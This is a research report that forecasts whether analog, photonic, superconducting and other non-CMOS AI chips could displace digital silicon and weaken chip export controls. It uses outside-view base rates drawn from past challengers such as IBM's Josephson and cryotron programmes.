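# Forecasting alternative AI hardware from the record of earlier challengers to digital CMOS

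## What is being forecast, and why it matters for controlling AI chips

Nearly every processor on sale today, from phone chips to the accelerators that train AI models, uses digital CMOS (complementary metal–oxide–semiconductor) logic, which represents data as bits and is built from complementary pairs of silicon transistors. Since the 1950s, engineers have proposed many technologies to replace silicon digital logic, but none has done so in mainstream computing. Engineers are now developing new candidates for AI, including chips that compute using analog currents, light, superconducting circuits, neuron-like pulses or random noise.

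Investors want to know whether any of these alternatives will succeed. Governments, especially the United States, also care because they try to limit who can build powerful AI by limiting who can buy advanced chips. That policy works only because so few firms can make the chips. If AI moved to hardware that other factories could produce, the controls would be less effective.

### Digital CMOS

A transistor in a digital chip is a switch. The voltage on one terminal, the gate, controls whether current can flow between two others. CMOS uses two kinds of transistor. An n-type conducts when its gate voltage is high, and a p-type conducts when it is low. An inverter consists of a p-type transistor connected to the power supply and an n-type connected to ground, with a shared input and output. A high input connects the output to ground, making it low, and a low input connects it to the supply, making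 it high. Designers build other logic gates from slightly larger arrangements of these transistors, and combine logic gates into adders, memories and whole processors.

One transistor of each pair is always off, so the circuit draws significant current only while it switches, which keeps heat down. Each gate also pulls its output back towards the full supply voltage or ground despite small errors in its input, so signals can pass through very long chains of gates without decaying. Analog circuits lack this restoring step, so a 1% error in a voltage is a 1% error in the number it represents.

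Cost matters as much as physics. Manufacturers print transistors by photolithography, which projects a pattern onto a silicon wafer and forms enormous numbers of features in one exposure. The factory and the design are very expensive but each additional chip is cheap, so whoever sells the most chips can spread the fixed costs furthest. For decades the industry also shrank the transistor on a regular schedule. Shalf and Leland (2015) wrote in *Computing beyond Moore's Law* that rivals therefore faced a technology that doubled its performance every 18 months and had huge economies of scale, a combination that "proved unbeatable except in relatively narrow niches". They thought the end of easy shrinking had changed those conditions, but saw no successor yet.

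### The arithmetic of neural networks

A layer of a neural network takes a list of numbers and multiplies it by a grid of learned numbers, the weights. Each output is a sum of products:

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies one pair of numbers and adds the result to a running total. A layer with n inputs and m outputs needs m × n of these operations. *bitSMM* (2026) reports that MobileNet_v2, a small image-recognition network, requires about 330 million, and the original Vision Transformer about 110 billion. Accelerators devote much of their silicon to this operation. *Tools and Methodologies for System-Level Design* (2025) describes the matrix unit of Google's Tensor Processing Unit as a grid of 256 × 256 multiply-accumulate circuits, or 65,536 in all.

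Such a narrow workload attracts developers of devices that multiply efficiently and do little else, but these devices would speed up training less than the count of operations suggests. *Data Movement Is All You Need* (Ivanov, Dryden and colleagues, 2020) profiled the training of one layer of BERT, an early language model, on Nvidia GPUs. Matrix multiplication made up 99.8% of the arithmetic but only 61% of the running time. The rest went on normalisation and other light operations, which spend most of their time moving data to and from memory. On those figures, a device that multiplied matrices instantly would speed up the layer by a factor of 1/0.39, or about 2.6. The measurement is six years old and the exact split varies with model and software, but *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (Xu, Banerjee and Gupta, 2025) still found that data movement increasingly determines efficiency.

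### The main alternatives

**Analog in-memory computing** reduces data movement by multiplying inside the memory that holds the weights. An analog machine represents a number as the size of a physical quantity, such as a voltage. Here, each weight is stored as the conductance of a memory cell in a grid, and inputs are applied as voltages along the rows. Each cell passes a current equal to voltage times conductance, and the currents add up on the shared column wire, so the array completes a matrix-vector multiplication in a single step (*ROMER*, 2026). The surrounding system is still digital, so signals must be converted on the way in and out. Xu and colleagues warn that the converters, calibration and cell imperfections can offset the energy savings.

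**Photonic computing** encodes numbers in light and multiplies them as the light crosses a chip. Many wavelengths can share one channel, so many calculations run in parallel. *Harnessing Photonics for Machine Intelligence* (Zhu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) describes current designs as special-purpose and mostly analog, with lasers, converters and electronic memory around the optical core. In the paper's model, the power a converter draws doubles with each extra bit of precision, so eight-bit conversion takes sixteen times as much power as four-bit conversion at the same speed.

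**Superconducting computing** uses circuits, typically made of niobium, cooled to a few degrees above absolute zero, where they carry current without resistance. Their switches emit tiny voltage pulses, and the presence or absence of a pulse represents a bit. These circuits perform ordinary digital logic. Superconducting quantum computers use some of the same materials but work on a different principle.

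**Neuromorphic computing** imitates how the brain signals. Artificial neurons send a brief spike only when their input crosses a threshold, so the chip uses energy mainly when neurons spike. The saving shrinks as spikes become more frequent, and Xu and colleagues consider it most robust in always-on sensing, where the data are sparse.

**Thermodynamic computing**, or probabilistic computing, uses the random noise that other chips suppress. Its circuits fluctuate between states with probabilities that the designer sets, so reading them repeatedly produces random samples. Some AI methods need many such samples. Today's large models mostly need matrix multiplication, so the usefulness of this hardware for AI depends on either different models or ways of turning linear algebra into a sampling problem.

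In principle, none of the analog machines can do anything a digital one cannot, so they compete on speed, energy and money. Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues (2026), in *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century*, review proofs that an idealised analog computer that has to tolerate small disturbances can compute exactly what a digital computer can.

### How a chip computes, and where it comes from

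Whether a chip computes digitally and whether it comes from a silicon fab are separate questions, but discussions of "post-silicon" or "post-digital" hardware often conflate them. The term "CMOS" adds to the confusion because it names both a style of digital circuit and the family of factory processes used to make it. Those processes also produce analog circuits, such as image sensors and radio chips.

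An analog AI chip in CMOS computes differently from a GPU but can be made on the same production line. A niobium chip can need a different factory even if it is digital, like a GPU.

| Hardware | How it represents data | Manufacturing base |
|---|---|---|
| GPU, TPU | Digital | Leading-edge silicon fab |
| Analog in-memory | Analog, with digital circuits around it | Silicon fab, sometimes with added memory materials |
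| Photonic | Mostly analog | Silicon fab for the optical chip; lasers from other materials |
| Superconducting | Digital | Niobium process line |
| Neuromorphic | Digital or analog | Silicon fab, in most designs |
| Thermodynamic | Random states, digital or analog | Silicon fab, in most prototypes |

"Silicon fab" is a broad term. Only a few factories can make the smallest current generation of transistors, while many can make larger ones. Photonic components gain little from the finest printing, because the wavelength of light prevents them from being made very small. The manufacturing column is the most relevant one for a government that wants to restrict access to AI hardware.

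### Why governments use chips to control AI

Frontier AI takes data, algorithms and computing power, or "compute". *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) gives the standard argument for regulating compute. Data and algorithms can spread at almost no cost once someone publishes them, whereas compute requires physical chips. Training a leading model takes thousands of these chips in a large, power-hungry data centre, which is hard to hide. Whoever holds the chips can stop others from using them, and regulators can count them and measure their speed.

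The supply chain is also highly concentrated. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns, a technology that took decades and billions of dollars to develop. In 2020 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for chips at the 10-nanometre generation and below, and Samsung had the rest. Nvidia's share of data-centre GPU design was above 90%. These shares are several years old, but competitors need a long time to acquire the necessary capital and know-how. Each of these stages is a chokepoint, meaning it has so few suppliers that a government with influence over them can decide who gets the product.

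The United States has acted on this logic. Its restrictions of October 2022 and October 2023 use performance thresholds to decide which AI chips need a licence for China, and they also cover chipmaking equipment. Some weaknesses of these controls are unrelated to new kinds of hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the controls rely on verifying who uses a chip after its sale, detecting diversion through third countries and blocking access through cloud services, but provide no way to do any of these. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that better algorithms may reduce the number of chips that dangerous AI requires. The controls may also encourage the development of competing hardware. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that each additional control gives a rival country more incentive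 to develop an alternative computing ecosystem.

Sastry and colleagues dealt with alternative hardware in a footnote. They wrote that neuromorphic chips are mainly useful for inference (running a finished model) and probably still need the silicon supply chain in the short term, while optical computing "remains mostly speculative". They added that better hardware would not remove the need for large amounts of compute. That last point is sound, but it doesn't address who would make the hardware. GESDA's *Unconventional Computing*, a survey of emerging science from a Geneva foundation, gives photonic hardware much better prospects, forecasting that it will become mainstream AI technology within five years.

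### The inside view and the outside view

GESDA's forecast starts from what light can do, which prototypes exist, and how fast AI's energy bills are rising. This is the inside view, which means judging a case by its own details. Taking the outside view means ignoring those details and looking at how often similar cases succeeded.

The distinction between an "internal" and an "external" approach goes back to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky (1977), who explained in *Intuitive Prediction* why the internal one tends towards optimism. A building opens on time only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes and the weather holds. Each failure is unlikely, but the chance of at least one may be substantial, and people judge it poorly by intuition. Suppose a new chip must likewise compute accurately enough, save energy even after counting the energy used for conversion, run existing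 software, be manufactured with few defects and win over cautious buyers. If each has an 80% chance and they are independent, the chance of all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) later traced over-optimistic forecasts to the same habit of anchoring on plans and scenarios.

Kahneman and Tversky's remedy was to start with a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to be informative, and find how its outcomes were distributed. The forecaster should then adjust the average for the particular case, but only as far as similar evidence has predicted outcomes in the past. If a publisher's first impressions of manuscripts have never predicted sales, the publisher should forecast average sales for every book, however brilliant it seems.

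They acknowledged that this method is hard to apply to new technology, because novel products can look too different from one another to compare. They suggested comparing percentage cost overruns instead of development costs, which are hard to compare across unrelated industries. For computing hardware, the equivalent is to ask whether each device took over the work its backers said it would, rather than how fast it was. They also observed that knowing a case well, or being intensely involved in it, makes the statistics of other cases seem irrelevant. Both conditions apply to anyone building a photonic processor.

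Still, some cases are different from earlier ones. Shalf and Leland's remark about the end of easy shrinking and the argument that neural networks suit analog hardware as earlier software never did are both claims that this case is different. Forecasting from the outside view while ignoring such claims would be as careless as forecasting from the inside view while ignoring the record. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo proposed dropping both terms because people use them in several senses, according to the entry *Inside vs. outside view* on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement. This report uses "outside view" only in its original sense of judging by the outcomes of similar past cases.

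### The questions to be forecast

A challenger is a technology that has serious funding and whose backers publicly propose it to take over mainstream computing work from silicon digital logic. The forecast concerns challengers in AI training and AI inference, taken separately, at the end of 2030 and the end of 2035:

- How likely is partial displacement, in which a challenger supplies at least a tenth of new capacity?
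- How likely is displacement, in which it supplies most new capacity?
- If a challenger does reach a tenth, how likely is it that its chips come from factories outside today's chokepoints?

The risk that new hardware poses to export controls is roughly the probability that it partly displaces digital CMOS, multiplied by the probability that, if it does, it can be made without the supply chain the controls rely on. A photonic accelerator could take a fifth of the inference market and leave the controls largely intact if it still needed a companion chip from TSMC.

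## Deciding which past technologies count as challengers and what counts as success

To take the outside view, a forecaster needs a list of past challengers and a record of how each one fared. Neither exists ready-made, and the choices made in compiling them can change the success rate. Someone who counts every device proposed for a computer will probably find a lower rate than someone who counts only funded programmes. Gallium arsenide lost to silicon in computing but sells well in mobile phone amplifiers, so whether it counts as a success depends on whether the forecast is about computing or any commercial use. The forecaster should therefore write down the rules for what counts as a challenger and as a success before counting.

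### The reference-class problem

Any single case belongs to many possible reference classes, and their success rates differ. A photonic AI chip, for example, can be classed as an attempt to replace silicon logic, an attempt to compute with light, or a new type of accelerator. Two remarks by the IBM physicist Robert Keyes illustrate the difference. In 1992 he wrote that three devices had proved fit for large computing systems: the relay, the vacuum tube and the transistor. In 2008 he wrote that "no solid state rival of the transistor has appeared" in four decades. The historian Cyrus Mody quotes the earlier remark in *The Diverse Ecology of Electronic Materials* (2017) and the later one in *Between research and development* (2016). On Keyes's account, the class of all computer switches contains three successes, and the class of solid-state rivals to the transistor contains none.

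Critics of the outside view complain of "reference-class tennis", in which each side keeps proposing the class that suits it. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Zach Freitas-Groff gathered reference classes for the risk of human extinction from superhuman AI. Different ways of combining them gave starting probabilities from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. He still found the exercise useful, because some classes are more plausible than others and because it shows which class a person must rely on to reach a high or low number. For computing hardware, this suggests calculating the base rate for a few nested classes and showing how much it varies among them.

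### Lists by sceptics and lists by promoters

Nobody keeps a register of failed computing technologies, so the candidates have to come from lists that other people published. The best-known one is by Rolf Landauer, who helped IBM judge new devices. He published it in 1990, having already printed the same seven "supposedly broadly applicable logic schemes" in *Can We Switch by Control of Quantum Mechanical Transmission?* (1989):

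- Gunn-effect logic, which uses pulses that form in gallium arsenide under a strong electric field
- tunnel diodes, two-terminal devices that rely on quantum tunnelling
- ferrite-core logic, built from small magnetic rings
- electroluminescent-photoconductor schemes, which pair light sources with light-sensitive materials
- fluid logic, which uses jets of gas or liquid
- parametric microwave logic, which represents a bit by the phase of an oscillation
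- Josephson junctions, superconducting switches with a very thin insulating barrier

Landauer chose these schemes because they had "come and go[ne]". He would have left out any scheme that had succeeded, so the list's success rate is zero by construction. Forecasters can take names for a reference class from the list, but not a base rate.

The sceptics also all worked at IBM. The physicist Alan Fowler's *On Some Modern Uses of the Electron in Logic and Memory* (1997) covers six of Landauer's seven schemes, omitting only fluid logic. This overlap is weak evidence that few cases are missing, because Fowler knew Landauer's articles and recommended them to his readers. Both lists also omit the cryotron, an earlier superconducting switch on which IBM once had a team of 100. Keyes was a close friend of Landauer's, and his group at IBM had itself worked on the Gunn effect and superconducting devices,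 according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Robert W. Keyes* (2012).

Sceptics can also overstate their case. Keyes (2001) wrote that none of the transistor's proposed replacements "has had any impact on computing." But Landauer acknowledged that parametric logic had run working computers in Japan.

Promoters' lists of challengers are longer. The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), the industry's shared planning document, had a chapter on devices that might follow CMOS. *Emerging Research Devices* (ITRS, 2011) gave its long-term focus as finding a technology "to eventually replace digital CMOS". Its charts of speed and energy use relied on data from the scientists leading work on each device. Being listed also has publicity value. When the ITRS's successor, the IRDS, added topological transistors, the Australian research centre FLEET announced it in *Topological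 transistors added to IEEE International Roadmap* (Haworth, 2024).

Roadmaps drop their failures, which is the opposite flaw to that of Landauer's list. ITRS's *Beyond CMOS* (2015) dropped two proposed transistors, the BisFET and the excitonic FET, "due to limited progress". Someone who read only the latest edition would see mostly survivors. A dropped device may still have worked. Solomon's *Device Proposals beyond Silicon CMOS* (2010) reports that the 2007 roadmap dropped RSFQ, a family of superconducting logic, because engineers had built working prototypes but no market had appeared. The roadmaps publish "transition tables" that record additions and removals with brief reasons, so a forecaster can recover the dropped entries by pooling all the editions.

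Small projects are harder to find in the record. Landauer observed that people who need funding write papers and organise workshops, while sceptics have little reason to speak up and nobody has an incentive to write a "technical obituary" for an abandoned field. Old newspapers help to fill the gap. For example, Keyes (2009), in *The Long-lived Transistor*, recalls a 1985 *New York Times* headline, "Light, Not Electricity, Key to New Computers". The missing cases are probably failures or technologies that survived only in minor uses, since nobody would forget one that took over mainstream computing. Leaving them out makes displacement look more common than it was.

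### Four rules for inclusion

A technology counts as a challenger only if its backers publicly proposed that it take over a mainstream class of computing. This rule excludes the SQUID, a sensitive magnetometer that uses the same physics as Josephson logic but was never meant to compute. *The Tunnel Diode* (1960), in the company newsletter *Lenkurt Demodulator*, predicted that tunnel diodes would affect communications and electronics as much as the transistor had. That isn't a proposal to take over computing, so whoever classifies the cases would need another document to count tunnel diodes as a challenger.

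The aim rule also removes many roadmap entries. For the nearer term, the 2011 edition focused on special-purpose cores attached to CMOS chips. Such a core counts as a challenger only if its backers intend it to do most of the computing in a mainstream class, as the backers of an optical chip for AI inference might.

Someone must have published measurements of a **working logic circuit**. Gunn-effect logic passes, because *Transferred electron logic devices for gigabit-rate signal processing* (1976) reports gates with delays of about 50 picoseconds. Quantum cellular automata, which would pass signals along chains of tiny polarised cells, failed the test in 1997, when Fowler described them as unrealised. The rule makes the comparison fairer to today's AI hardware, much of which already exists as prototypes. A stricter rule could require a complete computer, which would shorten the list and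 probably raise the success rate by excluding more of the weak ideas.

A reasonable funding threshold for including a project is about a dozen full-time staff at its peak. Staff numbers are easier to compare across decades than budgets, which need correcting for inflation. IBM's Josephson programme peaked at around 125 people and $20 million a year in the early 1980s, and Mody estimates that the rival projects at AT&T and Sperry were about a tenth of that size. A threshold of twelve would include projects on that smaller scale, whereas a threshold of 100 would include the IBM Josephson and cryotron programmes but few others with known staff numbers. If no figure survives, the coder should enter "unknown" rather than assume the project was small.

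The programme must have been active in 1960 or later. Silicon replaced germanium as the main transistor material between 1960 and 1962, according to Fowler, so earlier projects were competing with other technologies. The cryotron qualifies because General Electric did not give it up until around 1962, after engineers saw the potential of the silicon integrated circuit.

Parametric logic is a borderline case. *Fashions in Science and Technology* (Landauer, 1997) recounts that John von Neumann filed his patent on the idea in 1954, when the technology to beat was the vacuum tube, and that the transistor had overtaken it by the early 1960s. Including parametric logic is safer, because excluding a scheme that ran working computers would bias the record against challengers.

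All four thresholds are debatable, so the forecaster should repeat the count with looser and tighter versions.

| Class | Which technologies it contains | Effect on Landauer's seven |
|---|---|---|
| Broad | Any proposed since 1950 to replace the digital logic of its day, with no test of hardware or funding | Keeps all seven and adds many paper proposals |
| Main | Those that pass all four rules | Keeps those with adequate evidence of aim, hardware and funding |
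| Strict | Those in the main class that challenged CMOS itself, from about 1990 | Removes all seven |

### Cases that need a ruling

The strict class is too narrow to use alone because it includes only challengers to CMOS, which would exclude **Josephson logic**, the best-documented case. Bipolar transistors, another form of silicon logic, are faster than CMOS but use far more power, and they dominated high-speed computing until about 1990. When IBM reviewed its Josephson programme in 1980, it therefore asked whether Josephson logic could overtake silicon bipolar logic over the next 15 years. It repeated the comparison in 1983, adding gallium arsenide, and then cancelled the programme.

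The main class should include Josephson logic, because the bipolar chips it challenged had the advantages that CMOS has now. They were made of silicon, they kept getting smaller, and a large industry already made them. The coder should still record which technology was the incumbent, because IBM's reviewers compared Josephson logic with bipolar chips, which CMOS would replace within the 15 years they were considering.

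The set of challengers should exclude memory technologies that only store data. Landauer mentions magnetic bubble storage alongside Josephson logic as an idea that deserved serious examination, but Fowler notes that memory usually has less rigorous requirements than logic. Success in storage is therefore weak evidence that a new device could take over computing. Memory that also computes should be included. IRDS's *Beyond CMOS* (2023) lists devices for analog in-memory computing in its memory chapter, so excluding all memory would remove one of the main technologies to be forecast.

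Fowler included quantum parallelism among the possible successors to silicon, but Solomon set **quantum computing** aside as "in a class by itself". Solomon's choice suits this forecast better because quantum computers are usually promoted as machines that could solve certain problems conventional computers cannot, rather than as replacements for ordinary computing. A quantum computer proposed for mainstream AI training or inference would, however, satisfy the aim rule.

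Counting each laboratory's project as a separate failure would exaggerate the evidence, because projects that pursued the same idea shared the same physics and often the same problems. Superconducting logic, for example, includes the cryotron, the Josephson programmes and RSFQ. Researchers proposed all-optical logic soon after the semiconductor laser appeared in 1962, rejected it, and revived it in the 1980s. Landauer says the revival was no more successful.

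The main unit of counting should be the technology family, such as superconducting logic, with each attempt in a row beneath it. A new attempt begins when the device or the intended workload changes substantially. The Josephson work at IBM, AT&T and Sperry and in the Japanese government's programme of 1981 to 1989 counts as one attempt. Counting by attempt is still a useful check, because a later attempt can succeed where earlier ones failed. Engineers worked on thin-film transistors in the 1960s and 1970s, for example, but these became important only when liquid crystals created a use for them in flat-panel displays.

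### Grading the outcome

| Grade | Test |
|---|---|
| Displacement | The challenger supplies more than half of new capacity in a mainstream class of computing in at least one year |
| Partial displacement | It supplies at least a tenth, but never more than half |
| Absorption | It ships inside commercial systems, but silicon digital logic does most of the computing |
| Niche survival | It sells for at least five years in a specialised market outside mainstream computing |
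| Abandonment | Its main programmes have ended and no lasting product remains |
| Open | Its programmes continue and it has not yet met any other test |

Capacity here means the total operations per second of all systems sold in a year, because a count of chips would give a phone processor the same weight as a data-centre accelerator. If a technology meets several tests, the coder should enter the highest grade in the table and note the others. The five-year minimum for a niche is a judgement, meant to exclude products that sold only briefly.

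The "open" grade keeps a technology from counting as a failure just because it is young. Chester Carlson patented electrophotography, the basis of the photocopier, in 1938, and the first commercial product came 21 years later. Open cases should be left out of both the numerator and the denominator of the base rate.

Some technologies survive in uses their backers never intended. Carbon nanotubes were a leading candidate to succeed silicon in the 1990s. As far as Mody could tell, one company that made them had its only market success in the plastic carriers that hold silicon wafers inside chip factories. This counts as niche survival, but a forecaster can't use it to judge whether nanotubes can compute. The coding sheet therefore needs to record separately whether the surviving product does any computing.

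### Hybrids

Mody has a more basic objection to this kind of exercise. Drawing on the business historian Jonathan Zeitlin, he argues that mixed and intermediate forms are the rule in industrial history, and that clean replacements come mostly from how people tell it. Vacuum tubes kept decisive advantages over transistors in some uses for years, and they survive in high-end audio. IBM's System/360, which Mody calls perhaps the most commercially important computer ever, used hybrid circuits. Even the Josephson team built its superconducting chips on silicon, using methods from semiconductor factories. Classifying cases only by whether one technology replaced another will therefore miss much of what happened.

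The objection is right about the history, but it affects the lower grades much more than the top ones. Mody himself describes the alternatives to silicon as "dead ends or, at best, culs-de-sac". Counting hybrids properly would move some cases from abandonment to absorption, but none to displacement. A forecast also needs countable outcomes.

Hybrids need a rule for dividing the credit. In *Overview of Beyond-CMOS Devices and A Uniform Methodology for Their Benchmarking*, Nikonov and Young (2013) expected future chips to contain mostly CMOS devices, with a few others performing specialised functions. Judged by the number of devices, that would count as absorption. But if those few devices performed most of the multiplications in AI inference, they would have taken over the main work of a mainstream class. Credit should therefore go to the technology that performs most of the operations in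 the workload. This rule favours analog and photonic chips, because matrix multiplication accounts for a smaller share of a neural network's running time than of its arithmetic.

The coder should also record which factories and suppliers the challenger needed, because they are a separate question in the forecast. As Josephson chips approached production, for example, they depended on IBM's silicon manufacturing experts.

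### Guarding against hindsight

Evidence about a technology's aims and prospects should come from documents written before the outcome was known, because it is easy to believe afterwards that nobody sensible took a failed technology seriously. Keyes later became known as a harsh critic of unconventional devices, but in 1975 he called superconducting devices the most likely route to a much larger and faster computer. In *Physics Today* in 1970, Landauer described magnetic logic as still among the "serious contenders", but by 1989 he listed ferrite-core logic among the schemes that had come and gone.

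The reasons given for a technology's failure are less reliable than the evidence that it failed. The veterans of IBM's Josephson programme whom Mody interviewed now agree that the company was right to cancel it, though many disagreed at the time. They still differ on why it failed, with some blaming the difficulty of shrinking the memory, others switches that failed to reset, and others the unexpectedly fast progress of silicon. The sheet should have room for competing explanations, and two people should fill it in separately and record where they disagree.

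### Blank coding sheet

Use one sheet for each attempt, and group the sheets by family.

| Field | What to enter | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Family and attempt | For example, superconducting logic: cryotron | |
| Programmes included | Laboratories or companies, with start and end dates | |
| Where the case was found | Sceptic's list, promoter's list, press archive or other | |
| Stated aim | Quotation, speaker, date and class of computing | |
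| First working device | Year, what it did and who measured it | |
| Peak funding | Full-time staff and annual budget, or "unknown" | |
| Incumbent | Vacuum tube, germanium, silicon bipolar or CMOS, at the start and end | |
| Reference class | Broad, main or strict | |
| Highest share of new capacity | Percentage, year and class of computing | |
| Share of operations in hybrid systems | Percentage performed by the challenger | |
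| Manufacturing base | Factories, materials and suppliers it needed | |
| Outcome | Displacement, partial displacement, absorption, niche survival, abandonment or open | |
| Does the surviving product compute? | Yes, no or not applicable | |
| Reasons given for the outcome | Each explanation, with its source and date | |
| Second coder's grade | Grade and reason for any disagreement | |

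## What happened to the main challengers

None of the twelve attempts coded below displaced silicon digital logic in a mainstream class of computing. The Japanese parametron may have briefly held a tenth of a small national market around 1960. The others were abandoned or survive in products that do little or no computing.

Participants and historians have written about the superconducting programmes in detail. The entries on tunnel diodes, optical logic, analog neural chips and memristors rely more on well-known public facts, so their grades are less certain.

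### IBM's Josephson programme

A Josephson junction consists of two superconductors separated by an insulating layer so thin that current tunnels through it without any voltage. A slightly larger current, or a small magnetic field, makes a voltage appear within picoseconds (trillionths of a second). A computer can use the two states as 0 and 1.

Juri Matisoo began working on such switches at IBM in 1964 and soon borrowed vacuum equipment left over from the company's cryotron project. In 1966 he reported a junction that switched in under a nanosecond, and by 1967 he had a circuit that could store a bit, according to Mody.

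The low heat of Josephson gates was as attractive as their speed. Hayakawa (1986), in *Josephson computer technology*, explained that signals travelling between components took up more than 40% of a conventional computer's cycle time. Packing the components closer together would shorten the wires, but silicon chips would then overheat. Josephson gates gave off about a thousandth as much heat.

The National Security Agency (NSA) wanted a faster machine for breaking Soviet codes, and in late 1972 it agreed to pay about a quarter of the costs of IBM's Josephson programme. In 1977 Ralph Gomory, IBM's director of research, expanded the programme to find out whether a Josephson computer was commercially feasible. It peaked in the early 1980s at around 125 people and $20 million a year. Mody puts the total cost at roughly $250 million in 2016 dollars.

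At first, IBM's engineers compared their future computer with machines already on sale. In 1978 Matisoo hoped for a system 10 to 50 times as fast as the company's best mainframe. In 1980 the physicist Emerson Pugh led an "extendability study" that instead compared Josephson chips with the silicon bipolar chips IBM could expect over the next 15 years. Pugh's team estimated that Josephson chips might be three to six times as fast for the same power. The team also found that engineers had shrunk silicon circuits without the heat problems IBM had feared when the programme began.

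Both sides thought the study supported them. The NSA and the programme's leaders saw no reason to stop. Robert Gunther-Mohr, a physicist at IBM, wrote to Gomory that an advantage of "at most 3", with so much technical uncertainty, didn't justify the effort without major changes. At the end of 1980, 12 of the 15 members of a review task force voted to cancel.

Joseph Logue, one of the three dissenters, had helped IBM adopt transistors and integrated circuits. He thought the programme had been run so badly that nobody could tell whether the management or the technology was at fault. Gomory put him in charge and gave him two years to find out.

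### Punch-through and the missing memory

IBM's gates "latched": once a junction had switched to its voltage state, it stayed there until the supply current fell almost to zero. IBM therefore used an alternating supply that reversed direction at the end of each clock cycle, to reset every gate as the current passed through zero. Occasionally a gate failed to reset and went straight from a positive voltage to a negative one, a fault engineers called punch-through.

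*Superconductivity at IBM* (2012), by Gallagher, Harris and Ketchen, three veterans of that work, compares the junction to a particle rolling down a tilted washboard. Tilting the board the other way normally leaves the particle in a groove. Occasionally, though, the particle stops almost exactly on top of a ridge and stays there long enough for the new tilt to send it rolling in the opposite direction.

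The Bell Labs researchers who found the effect in 1971 predicted that it would never occur if the current reversed slowly enough. Later work at Berkeley and IBM showed that slower reversal makes the effect exponentially rarer but doesn't eliminate it. Even a tiny failure rate matters, because a computer with 100,000 gates and a 2-nanosecond cycle may need up to 50 trillion resets a second.

Slowing the reversal leaves the computer less time to compute. Gallagher and colleagues estimate that a large machine could perhaps compute for 75% of a 2-nanosecond cycle, which leaves 500 picoseconds for the reversal. A 1-nanosecond cycle would leave only 250 picoseconds, which was probably too short. IBM had gates that switched in 13 picoseconds, but punch-through made it hard to see how the whole machine could have a cycle much shorter than a nanosecond.

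The second problem was the cache, a small memory that has to keep up with the processor. IBM's design stored a bit as a current circulating in a superconducting loop. The magnetic flux through such a loop comes only in whole multiples of a fixed amount, the flux quantum. To hold one quantum, a loop needs roughly:

inductance × current ≈ flux quantum

Thermal noise set a practical minimum of about 100 microamps for the current in Josephson devices. At that current, the loop in a memory cell needed an inductance of about 20 picohenries, which takes up space on the chip. Finer lithography therefore couldn't shrink a memory cell the way it shrank a transistor. The circuits that read and wrote the cells tolerated very little manufacturing variation.

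IBM wanted a 4-kilobit cache chip that responded in about a nanosecond, but never produced a robust design. In the early 1980s the team ran its most complex system, a signal path through three chips, with a cycle time of 3.7 nanoseconds, compared with 58 nanoseconds for IBM's 3033 mainframe. But the cache was behind schedule, so the engineers substituted a length of transmission line that delayed the signal by 1 nanosecond.

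Manufacturing went better than critics had predicted. A pilot line at East Fishkill, New York, met most of its tolerance targets by mid-1983. But Pugh's second study, which also considered gallium arsenide, was still more negative than his first. The remedies for noise and punch-through would reduce speed, and the memory cells seemed even less likely to shrink. By then it appeared that Josephson machines would be only about three times as fast as silicon ones at launch, even with a working cache, and that the lead would probably narrow afterwards. IBM cancelled the programme on 23 September 1983.

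Veterans still disagree about whether silicon's progress, punch-through or the memory mattered most. Gallagher and colleagues rank silicon's progress first, noting that silicon sales paid for further improvements. Logue complained that many of the team's 50 PhDs cared more about individual publications than about the programme. Most of the veterans Mody met would reject that criticism, but they acknowledge that the team took a long time to settle basic choices, such as whether to use lead or niobium.

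These explanations are compatible. Punch-through and the memory problem reduced the speed advantage, and silicon's progress made the remaining advantage too small to justify the cost. If silicon had stalled in 1980, a threefold lead might have been worth several more years of work on the cache. The outcome grade is abandonment, although IBM got about 90 patents and some of its later technical leaders from the programme.

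### Superconducting logic before and after IBM

**The cryotron**, which Dudley Buck of MIT presented in 1955, was the first superconducting switch proposed for computers. It used the magnetic field from one wire to stop another from superconducting. In 1956 IBM's Richard Garwin proposed a large computer with a 10-nanosecond cycle. The NSA's Project Lightning, which paid for part of IBM's work, aimed to make computers a thousand times faster. From 1958 it spent 85% of its money on cryogenic technology.

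IBM's best result under Project Lightning was a 40-bit memory chip with 135 cryotrons. In 1962 its researchers found that individual cryotrons could be up to 100 times slower than expected, because the boundary between the superconducting and normal states moved slowly through the metal. IBM then aimed for cheap memory instead of fast logic, and gave up in early 1965, when magnetic memory looked like a better buy. In its final report, the project team blamed immature manufacturing. Arthur D. Little, a consulting firm with its own cryotron programme, still made a thin-film memory circuit in 1965.

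*Computer Applications of Josephson Junctions* also attributes the failure to slow switching and a premature attempt at integration. Its third explanation, the lack of a theory of superconductivity, is less convincing because John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer published one in 1957, eight years before IBM stopped.

**Japan's Josephson work** continued after IBM's ended. The government's Supercomputer Project, which ran from 1981 to 1989, aimed for 10 billion calculations a second, about 20 times the speed of existing supercomputers, according to Electronic Design's *Japanese project aims at supercomputer that executes 10 gflops*. The project funded Josephson junctions, gallium arsenide and another fast type of transistor in parallel. Fransman (2009), in *The High-Speed Computing System for Scientific and Technological Uses Project*, explains that companies had underinvested because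 the long-run prospects were so uncertain.

Japanese engineers solved some of IBM's problems. IBM had built most of its circuits from lead alloys, which were soft and could change during storage at room temperature. Hayakawa's group at the government's Electrotechnical Laboratory switched to niobium compounds and built a 650-gate multiplier that took a nanosecond per multiplication. In 1988 Fujitsu demonstrated a 1.1 GHz 4-bit processor and a 4-kilobit memory, the size IBM had wanted. The Electrotechnical Laboratory later connected four chips into what *A multichip superconducting microcomputer ETL-JC1* describes as the first Josephson computer able to run a stored program. The computer had more than 22,000 junctions and used only 6.2 milliwatts, not counting refrigeration.

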